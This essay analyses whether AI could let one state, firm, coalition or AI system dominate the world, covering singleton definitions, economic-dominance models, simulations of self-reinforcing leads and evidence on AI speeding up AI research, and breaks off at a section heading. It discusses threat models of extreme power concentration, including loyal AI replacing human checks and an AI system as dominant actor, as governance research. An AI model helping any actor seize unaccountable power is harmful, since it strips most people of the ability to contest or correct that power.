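# Would a world dominated by one actor be desirable? Lock-in, accountability and pluralism in long-term AI strategy

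## The question and why strategy depends on it

Artificial intelligence may one day let a single state, company, coalition, small group or AI system gain more power than everyone else combined could resist. People who study AI governance (the laws, institutions and agreements that steer the technology) disagree about how likely that is and whether it would be bad. Some fear global tyranny, while others think a single authority could end arms races and great-power war. The disagreement matters now because governments and companies are already choosing policies that make such an actor more or less likely.

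A government or laboratory that leads in AI can extend its lead, give some of it up, or share what it has. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, favors the first option for countries. It argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States and its allies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Yet its chief executive also wants to give up some of the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep pace. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A leader that preferred to share could publish its models for anyone to run.

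Each course assumes a view of what a one-actor world would be like. Extending a lead makes sense if the rivals would do worse things with the same power. Sharing makes sense if several holders of power would restrain one another better than the best of them would restrain itself. Slowing down makes sense if the leader can tolerate whoever catches up. Amodei worries about this too, warning that not building AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. None of these companies asks for a world with one actor in charge, but all of them are acting on some guess about how bad it would be and how much that depends on who the actor is.

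### From a lead in AI to a dominant actor

A dominant actor is a state, company, coalition, group or AI system whose power over the world's main decisions no rival or combination of rivals can contest. The only employer in a remote mining town comes close on a small scale if it also owns the houses, the shop and the road out, because the townspeople may all object and still change nothing. The opposite of a world dominated by one actor is a plural order, in which several actors keep enough independent power to check one another.

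AI could allow one actor to dominate the world because it might replace the work that every ruler and company has had to get from other people. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all or nearly all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as people. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which it could do without being fully general.

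The speed of AI progress also matters. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up research further. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains that the first project to automate AI research might pull ahead before its competitors began explosions of their own. The first explosion might also fizzle, and competitors would then catch up.

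*AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build AGI could become able to dominate the world. The project must decide whose instructions the system will ultimately obey, and the obvious answer is its own governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board controls systems far beyond anyone else's. It may then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The board could still hand power back by publishing the models or giving them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice.

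Such a board's choices might last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely. For example, a country could have chosen to drive on either side of the road at the start, but after a century of road-building hardly anyone expects it to switch. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses the same definition rather than describing lock-in as a trap with no exit, because rulers who could change course but never want to would settle the future just as firmly.

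### What counts as a singleton

The older word for a world under one authority is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) applies it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency can be a group, much as a club can give the last word on everything to an annual meeting where hundreds of members vote.

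Both powers concern what the agency at the top can do. Bostrom leaves open who belongs to it and how it makes decisions, so a democratic world republic can qualify on the same terms as a world dictatorship. A world parliament would qualify, for example, if it could tax every province and stop any of them from breaking away. The United Nations has neither power. A superintelligent machine could have both and hardly ever use them, enforcing a few background conditions while people went about their lives without noticing it. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, because its power would then have an outside rival.

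Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no ruler. In one, all advanced cultures might come to hold fundamentally the same values, and he counts them together as one agency. In the other, a moral code might spread because its followers favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can detect cheats, joining benefits even those who care nothing for the code, until everybody has joined. If the code were detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, the result would be a singleton. So a singleton need not contain a dominant actor, and an argument against world dictators is not automatically an argument against singletons.

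Stead and Hobbs use a narrower and darker idea in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They adapt the sociologist Max Weber's account of power, in which an actor has power to the extent that it can secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They define extreme AI-driven concentration as having three components.

First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. This could happen through a gap in access to the best models, which might widen gradually, open rapidly in an intelligence explosion, or appear at once if somebody hacked or seized the systems. Control of chips and data centres could have the same effect, and so could ordinary AI in the hands of a government that already has a strong security apparatus. Next, the actor uses its power to disempower most people through coups and surveillance, the loss of wages, armed force, or control over what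 people know and believe. Finally, the arrangement becomes entrenched until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Stead and Hobbs describe several mechanisms for this last component. Until now, heads of state have relied on generals, spies and senior officials, any of whom might betray them. Ordinary people have had leverage because rulers needed them to work, fight in the army and obey the law. Loyal AI systems could replace both groups. A self-reinforcing lead could shut out foreign challengers, and AI systems could preserve a leader's values after the leader's death. A society might also come to depend on the systems so heavily that it had no alternative to them.

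That definition includes severe disempowerment, so it largely settles whether extreme concentration is desirable. This suits the purpose of finding points where policy could intervene, but not a judgement about one-actor worlds in general. A world republic that kept its citizens' rights intact would fall outside the definition despite being a singleton. The definition could also cover five governments jointly ruling everyone else, even though they are more than one actor.

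### Number, accountability and variety

Arguments about dominance often conflate how many actors decide at the top, whether they answer to anyone, and how varied their values are, although each can change without the others.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum of how widely power is spread, from one centrally controlled superintelligence to a diverse network of AI agents and human actors, with most imaginable worlds somewhere between. Accountability is an actor's duty to give information and reasons to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The treasurer of a parents' association is accountable if the members can see the accounts and vote for someone else. Pluralism means that those who hold power have different values and ways of life, and that everyone else has room to differ too. A traders' committee is plural in this sense if the halal butcher, the vegan café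 and the betting shop all have seats.

| Imagined world | Who decides at the top | To whom they answer | Variety of values at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World dictatorship | One person | Nobody | None |
| Democratic world republic | One government | Voters and courts | Potentially great |
| Two rival dictatorships | Two people | Nobody, though each must reckon with the other | Perhaps very little |
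| Dominant coalition of democracies | One coalition of several governments | Its own voters, but not outsiders | Moderate |
| Many states with the same values | Many governments | Varies from state to state | Little |

The coalition is a single actor made up of several governments. In Forethought's preferred version, member countries have fixed shares of the vote and must renegotiate the whole arrangement after a set number of years. If one government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it, but people outside the coalition would still face a single power. Bostrom likewise insists that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

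His world of converged cultures is the reverse case, with many actors and one outlook. Forethought imagines a grimmer example, in which Stalin can copy his own mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Counting the members of that regime would not show how much their opinions varied. It is therefore better to count power-holders, meaning people whose values have a real share in deciding how the world's resources are used. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* treats extra power-holders partly as a means to variety, because the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one will support a rare but important value.

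Having several actors does not guarantee accountability either. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that two countries compete over AI while the rest of the world has little say in how anyone builds, tests or governs it. The same problem arises when companies compete. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected less to the slowdown than to who would be in charge of it, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Even with two superpowers and half a dozen laboratories, most people have no way to hold any of them to account.

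### A dominant firm, a leading state and a singleton

The word "dominant" also covers positions of very different scale. Nvidia, the chip designer, took 83 per cent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. It dominates that one market, but it depends on manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and it must obey governments that could regulate it or break it up. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as one per cent of world output.

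A leading state has far more power than a private firm. It has an army and a tax system, and it can take over a company on its own soil, which is Forethought's main reason for thinking that a firm is the least likely candidate to become a world government. But no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and others can combine against even the largest. The line between firms and states is also less clear than it was. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, describes a contest between the United States and China in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. Rivalling a state still falls far short of holding the position of a singleton, which no opposing coalition could overturn and which nobody has ever held.

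### Why a probability is not enough

Even if researchers agreed on the chance that a leader could reach that position, they would still not know what to do. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI probably could become economically dominant, but only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. Readers who welcome dominance by that country will see this as a case for strict export controls, while those who dread it will see a case for letting the technology spread.

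A little algebra makes the point exact. Let $p_s$ be the probability of dominance if the leader follows strategy $s$, let $D$ be the value of a dominated world, and let $P$ be the value of a plural order. The expected value of the strategy is

$$E(s) = p_s D + (1 - p_s) P$$

and the difference between extending a lead and sharing it is

$$E(\text{extend}) - E(\text{share}) = (p_{\text{extend}} - p_{\text{share}})(D - P).$$

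Suppose extending the lead raises the chance of dominance from 10 to 30 per cent. If a dominated world is worth 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a plural one 60, extending the lead lowers expected value by 4 points. If the values are reversed, it raises expected value by 4 points. The probabilities affect the size of the change, but whether it is a gain or a loss depends on which world is worth more.

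It also matters who would win. Suppose the chance that somebody dominates is 30 per cent whatever the leader does, but racing shifts 10 of those percentage points from a dictator, whose world is worth 10, to a coalition of democracies, whose world is worth 50. Racing then raises the expected value by 4, even for someone who values a plural order at 60 and would rather nobody won. Much of the case for staying ahead has this form. The argument can fail if the race itself lowers the value of every outcome, and 80,000 Hours warns that a struggle for total power could make the contenders more willing to take dangerous bets.

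From the beginning, Bostrom separated the question of whether a singleton would form from the question of whether it would be good. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and he wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The chance that one actor comes to dominate also depends on what developers and societies choose. Amodei (2026) makes the same point about the risks of AI in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

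Choosing between extending, sharing and giving up a lead therefore takes several judgements, and the later ones lean on the earlier:

1. Could a lead in AI become economic dominance, or would trade and copying wear it away?
2. Which actor would probably dominate: a company, a state, a coalition or an AI system?
3. Would its dominance last?
4. What could one dominant actor do that many actors cannot, such as putting an end to arms races?
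5. Who would gain from an economy in which AI had concentrated wealth?
6. Could anyone hold a dominant actor to account, given Bostrom's warning that a bad singleton would have no healthier neighbours to correct it?
7. How many independent holders of power would be best?
8. What should governments and laboratories choose before transformative AI arrives, while most of these answers remain uncertain?
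9. Which conclusions do the arguments support, and what evidence would settle the rest?

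## Whether a lead in AI could become economic dominance

The countries that industrialised first grew much faster than the rest, in what economic historians call the Great Divergence. In the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), White House economists ask whether AI could cause another. They cite private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024, which came to more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion across the European Union. The economists are hardly neutral, since their paper credits the Trump administration with laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

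Under most of these forecasts, AI would not raise output enough to make anyone dominant. The estimated gains range from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. If AI raised American output by 7 per cent, a middling estimate, and nobody else's, the American share of world output would rise from 25 per cent to about 26 per cent. Even a 45 per cent gain would raise it only to 33 per cent.

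Those estimates all assume that AI will take over only part of human work. The Council of Economic Advisers leaves AGI largely outside its analysis, but it cites an older model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and growth reaches 45 per cent a year, enough to double output in less than two years. The serious argument for economic dominance starts from a world like this.

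### How faster growth could widen a lead

Tom Davidson of Forethought made that argument in 2025. He was interested in the economic route to dominance because a country could follow it without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

In recent history, countries have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times as big as Britain's and both double, it is still eight times as big. A leader could grow at the same rate as other countries for a century without getting closer to dominance.

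AGI could change this by letting an economy make its own workers. Today, a furniture maker can use profits to buy more saws but must then find people to use them, and profits cannot quickly increase the number of people. If robots and AI systems could do all the work, profits could buy workers too, and the extra output would pay for still more. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

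The simplest version makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size:

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt}=kY \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is output at the start, $t$ is time in years and $k$ is the strength of the feedback. A larger economy starts with a higher growth rate, and that rate rises as the economy grows. If two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, with $k = 1/6000$ and no trade or copying between them, the leader initially grows at 1 per cent a year and the follower at 0.67 per cent.

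| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower almost triples its output and still ends up with 2 per cent of the total. The equation is unrealistic near the end, because it gives the leader infinite output in year 100. Real growth would slow as technology approached its physical limits. But one country could far outproduce the rest without infinite output. Davidson thinks its output would have to double every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that the best possible technology could double AI labour and physical infrastructure in weeks.

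### Trade and foreign suppliers

The example assumes that the countries do not trade with each other. If countries trade, the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. A United States with 25 per cent of world output could not outgrow the other 75 per cent if those countries traded with one another, because their combined economy would grow faster. Davidson therefore sets a higher threshold, under which the leader needs more than half of world output before its lead starts to widen.

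He thinks an AI leader could plausibly achieve economic dominance. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The estimate makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from one-third to eight-thirds, since the American share is already a quarter and cannot itself grow eightfold. A coalition of the United States and its allies would need a smaller rise because they already produce more than half of the world's output, while a single company would have to start from less than 1 per cent.

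But no country makes everything it needs. An America that cut off trade would have to rediscover the know-how of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that the losses could be brief and shared by all countries. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with 60 per cent of the total would still have 60 per cent, and at post-AGI growth rates it would soon recover. The leader could also use the threat of cutting off trade to negotiate a deal that kept trade going and preserved its lead, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

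This reply depends on the break hurting everyone about equally. Suppose the leader loses its supply of chip machines and falls from 60 to 20, while the others fall only from 40 to 20. The leader would then have lost the majority its plan required. Much therefore depends on who can replace missing suppliers sooner. Better AI would help the leader do that, but the leader would still need time to build the factories.

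### Copying and the price of preventing it

Davidson has the most trouble with technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others through trade, copying, publication or theft. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover, which helps explain why Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. AI already spreads this way. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph relating the model's performance to the computing power used while answering. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

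Ordinary trade would spread the technology abroad even without theft. AGI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI company would have a strong incentive to sell its systems' advice to German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany, where those robots would build more. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might also keep most of the profit.

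A government could forbid such sales, but this would make everyone poorer, including its own country. Suppose free trade would take the leader from 60 to 90 and everyone else from 40 to 70, while restrictions would hold the leader to 80 and the others to 45. The leader would then have 64 per cent of the total with restrictions, compared with 56 per cent under free trade. A country would restrict trade only if it wanted dominance more than prosperity, and Davidson doubts that the United States is united enough to do it. Its companies compete for foreign customers, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He finds it easier to imagine such restrictions coming from a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI, or from a coalition that extended today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

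Copying might also become harder even if no government tried to prevent it. Engineers usually copy a machine by working out how it works, and AI systems far beyond human ability might design machines that no human engineer could understand. Followers whose AI was only a few months behind would have much less trouble. How easily technology spreads after AGI therefore depends on how far behind the followers are when it arrives, which is a reason to measure today's gap between AI developers.

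Potential members of a dominating bloc also have a reason to stay out of it. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule against forming the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a coalition together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. His second point depends on the government still controlling the people and companies that owned its AI.

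### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that learned to collect the rest could in principle raise its output enormously, provided it had enough raw materials. But if each country claimed energy in proportion to its economy, a country with 60 per cent of world output would take 60 per cent of the energy and be no more dominant than before. It would increase its share only if arriving early let it keep others out, so that with 60 per cent of the economy it could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Davidson considers this plausible but does not try to settle the question. Other countries would have reason to resist unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

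Even dividing space resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead last. Once the leader had discovered everything worth discovering, followers could copy the remaining technology and catch up. But if the leader had 90 per cent of world output at the time of the division, it would still own 90 per cent of the space resources after losing its technological lead. Space therefore better explains how a country might keep its dominance than how it would gain it.

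### A model of leads that feed themselves

It remains unclear whether followers could close gaps by copying faster than a leader could widen them. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models these opposing effects. The title is RAND's term for a condition in which economic feedback widens a leader's advantage until followers can no longer contest it. Sytsma divides the world into two blocs and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour.

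The model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, $\Delta x$, is the difference in the quality of their technology, and the deployment gap, $\Delta z$, is the difference in how widely they use AI. The hardware gap, $\Delta h$, covers things like chips, data centres and electricity, and a capital gap covers everything else an economy builds. All the gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about a hundred times as much.

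When the initial head start has faded and hardware is plentiful, two equations decide whether the leader pulls away:

$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt}=\lambda_x\Delta x+\beta\Delta z, \qquad \frac{d\Delta z}{dt}=\rho\Delta x+\lambda_z\Delta z$$

The two $\lambda$ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative $\lambda_x$ means the technology gap shrinks through copying, and at −0.14 it would halve in about five years. A negative $\lambda_z$ means the deployment gap shrinks, because followers adopt AI too and the leader runs out of new places to use it. The other two terms link the gaps. If a tax office installs an AI clerk, developers learn from its mistakes how to improve it ($\beta$), and the improvement leads more tax offices to install one ($\rho$).

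If both $\lambda$ terms are negative, the leader pulls away when

$$\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z$$

so that the loop between technology and deployment is stronger than the forces closing the gaps. Suppose the leader starts with both gaps at 0.5. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is their sum, 1.0, which makes the leader 2.7 times as rich. Now set $\beta$ and $\rho$ to 0.3 and both $\lambda$ terms to −0.2. In the first year each gap tends to lose 0.10 through copying and saturation but gain 0.15 from the loop. The condition holds, since 0.09 is greater than 0.04, and both gaps grow by about 10 per cent a year. The leader is 15 times as rich after ten years and 100 times as rich after a little over 15.

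With $\beta$ and $\rho$ at 0.1 instead, the product is 0.01 and the same head start fades. The gaps shrink by about 10 per cent a year, and after 20 years the leader is 14 per cent richer than the follower. The two cases differ only in how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other, since the leader's initial technological advantage and the speed at which followers can copy it are the same in both.

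A shortage of hardware can protect the leader, even though it stops the leader from deploying AI as fast as it would like. The leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, use that hardware to deploy more AI, learn from the deployment and become richer still. If $\mu$ is the strength of this reinvestment and $\lambda_h$ is the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself, the leader can pull away when $\beta\mu>\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$. The shortage then protects the leader because the follower can't afford to build the hardware it lacks.

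Slow investment in ordinary capital delays all this without reversing it, at least while hardware is plentiful. With Sytsma's values, about 70 per cent of a combined lead in technology and deployment shows up in income at once, and the rest follows as the leader builds factories and equipment to match.

The model also allows for a positive $\lambda_x$, meaning that a technology gap is self-reinforcing. Sytsma uses this to represent an intelligence explosion. With a positive $\lambda_x$, a leader's technology gap grows even without any contribution from deployment or hardware.

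### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges 4,000 times and simulated each contest for 20 years. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. In 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on the set-up, the gaps tended to close. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. The remaining runs also diverged, but so slowly that the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer at the end.

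A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed the share of runs in which the follower caught up. The head start determined how large the gap was when the feedback became the main influence on it, but whether the gap then widened or narrowed depended on the feedback.

Self-reinforcing AI progress was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Of the 82 runs that reached it without such progress, 80 did so by reinvesting in hardware and 2 through the loop between technology and deployment. Sytsma reports in a companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that the median time to that gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

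Sytsma then let the follower fight back once the leader was five times as rich. Under full-stack denial, the follower tries to slow the leader's research and expansion, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips and other supplies. Under ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

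| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a leader that depends on hardware and deployment, because it attacks several parts of the loop at once. It works poorly against self-reinforcing research, partly because of how strong Sytsma assumed denial to be. Even strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06, so if $\lambda_x$ starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the leader continues to pull away. A policy that could push $\lambda_x$ below zero would have a much better chance of working, but the follower might not be able to do that to a richer rival.

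Sytsma concludes that the timing of a policy matters more than its strength. This holds best when progress is self-reinforcing, where strong denial prevented about 25 per cent of hundredfold gaps if it came early and far fewer if it came late. When progress is not self-reinforcing, strong denial did almost as well at a somewhat larger gap as at a small one, and the strength of the policy explains the entire difference between 30 and 93 per cent in the table.

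### How far the assumptions decide the result

Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every run with a positive $\lambda_x$ diverges. Because 62.5 per cent of that range is above zero, the choice of range ensured that more than half of the runs would diverge. The percentages therefore do not measure how likely divergence is, and Sytsma warns that the results are not forecasts.

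The results are more informative if we separate the two kinds of run. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive $\lambda_x$, and 1,942 of these, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, which is about 5.5 per cent. If $p$ is the probability that AI progress reinforces the leader's advantage, the chance of a hundredfold gap in this model is roughly

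$$0.78p+0.055(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 62.5 per cent, this gives Sytsma's average of about 51 per cent. Lowering $p$ to 10 per cent reduces the result to about 13 per cent. Most of the disagreement about dominance is therefore about the value of $p$, which is an input to the simulation.

The upper limit of 0.50 is shaky too. Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after copying. Multiplying these by the current rate of software progress, about 1.4 a year in logarithms, gives $0.25\times0.5\times3\times1.4$, or roughly 0.5. But this is the amount by which the logarithmic technology gap would widen in a year, whereas the model multiplies $\lambda_x$ by the size of the gap. The two agree only when the gap equals 1, meaning that the leader's technology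 is 2.7 times as good. A leader whose research was permanently four times as fast would widen the gap at a constant rate, not an accelerating one.

The terms for learning and deployment, $\beta$ and $\rho$, have even less evidence behind them. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either and draws both from 0 to 1. In about 65 per cent of such draws, their product exceeds 0.108, the highest value $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ can take when its terms are negative. In most of these cases, limited hardware is the main thing that stops the loop from running away. If real hardware limits are looser than the model's, the loop could matter far more than two runs in 4,000 suggest.

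Other choices in the model favour the leader. Followers catch up at a constant proportional rate, however far behind they are. Sytsma notes that if they caught up faster when the gap was larger, because they had more to copy, the gap would stop growing at some very large but finite size. He also leaves out alliances and assumes that nobody loses control of their AI.

Even a hundredfold gap in income would not by itself make the leader dominant. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Both Davidson and Sytsma set military power aside. A country that became rich enough might eventually develop defences against nuclear attack, but that would be a further step that could fail.

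### How quickly followers are catching up

The best public evidence on diffusion comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

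The lag behind the leaders on the day of release has not grown steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026 the lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the Chinese company Moonshot AI got Kimi K3 close to the frontier with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI had. This suggests that a lead in hardware may not be enough to hold off imitators.

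The followers appear further behind on other measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag in cybersecurity about twice the one Raschka found in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be closer to the truth. Companies also have unreleased models that public comparisons can't include.

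If AI progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. A leader three months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capabilities double every six months, but eight times as capable if they double every month.

Estimates differ on whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It also estimates that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. At those rates, open models would eventually catch up. Mozilla fitted these figures to data from the evaluation group METR. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable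 Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length doubling every four months for the most capable models, in which case open models would be improving only slightly faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a small difference between doubling times is weak evidence that the lag is shrinking.

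Models are also only part of an economy. A country can download Kimi K3.1 Pro in an afternoon, but it still needs data centres to run it and factories to put it to use. *Decisive Economic Advantage* makes this point about DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 seemed to show that Chinese developers could match American ones despite export controls. The release narrowed the technology gap but did not directly narrow the gaps in deployment and hardware. The model comparisons are therefore good evidence against a lasting monopoly on AI technology, but much weaker evidence that incomes would converge.

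### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most important term in Sytsma's model is $\lambda_x$, and in late 2026 outsiders got their first detailed look at something related to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data, and they guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

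The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. This is a small example of a leader restricting diffusion, although competition seems enough to explain it without any plan to outgrow the rest of the world.

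AI also helps less with some parts of research than with others. Newsroom America describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. If humans still have to choose what to investigate, that could slow the feedback loop as other tasks speed up. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

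For $\lambda_x$ to be positive, a company that is further ahead must pull away faster. Faster research at one company is not enough to show this, because all developers can speed up together if they get similar help from AI. Putting METR's doubling into Sytsma's formula gives a value of $\lambda_x$ of about 0.17, but only because the formula assumes that the leader alone has automated its research.

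Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from all developers. Anthropic may be accelerating faster than its competitors, as it would in the early stage of a self-reinforcing lead. But METR also suggests that the company's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Since the open models were still about three months behind in December, a runaway lead is not yet visible in the public record.

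### Signs that a leader is pulling away

Sytsma recommends watching the strength of the feedback instead of waiting for a particular breakthrough, and suggests measuring the growth of deployment, reinvestment in hardware and learning from use. By Davidson's argument, the leader's share of world output and its willingness to restrict trade are also worth watching.

| What to measure | Followers are catching up | The leader is pulling away |
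|---|---|---|
| Lag between the best models | It shrinks in months as progress speeds up | It stays the same or grows as progress speeds up |
| Help from AI in research | Developers who are behind speed up as much as the leader | The leader speeds up most, and more so as its lead grows |
| Learning from use | Rivals improve as fast with fewer users | Each new group of users gives the leader improvements that rivals cannot match |
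| Hardware | Rivals add computing power at least as fast in proportion to what they have | The leader's income from AI pays for faster growth than rivals can afford |
| Trade and output | Companies sell their best AI widely abroad | A country or coalition with more than half of world output keeps its best AI to itself |

No single advantage would be enough to secure economic dominance. A leader could have a large share of world output and lose it through trade, as Britain did, or have much better models but too few factories to profit from them. The worrying combination would be research that speeds up mainly for the leader while rivals lose access to the resulting discoveries.

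Public benchmarks would be slow to reveal a growing lead, because they would not include a model that a company used only for its own research. The most informative comparison is between the leader's unreleased models and those of its nearest rivals. To make it, outside evaluators would need similar access to several companies' models and permission to publish their findings.

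## Which actor would probably dominate

People who argue about a world under one actor often have a particular actor in mind. Supporters tend to picture a wise democratic alliance, and opponents picture a tyrant. But no government or laboratory can simply choose the winner. It can only change the odds, so the value of a dominated world is an average over everyone who might win, weighted by their chances:

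$$D=\sum_i q_i D_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that actor $i$ wins, given that somebody does, and $D_i$ is the value of the world that actor would run. If value is scored from 0 to 100, an actor with a 1 per cent chance of winning adds at most 1 point to the expected value, however good its world would be.

### How the contest selects the winner

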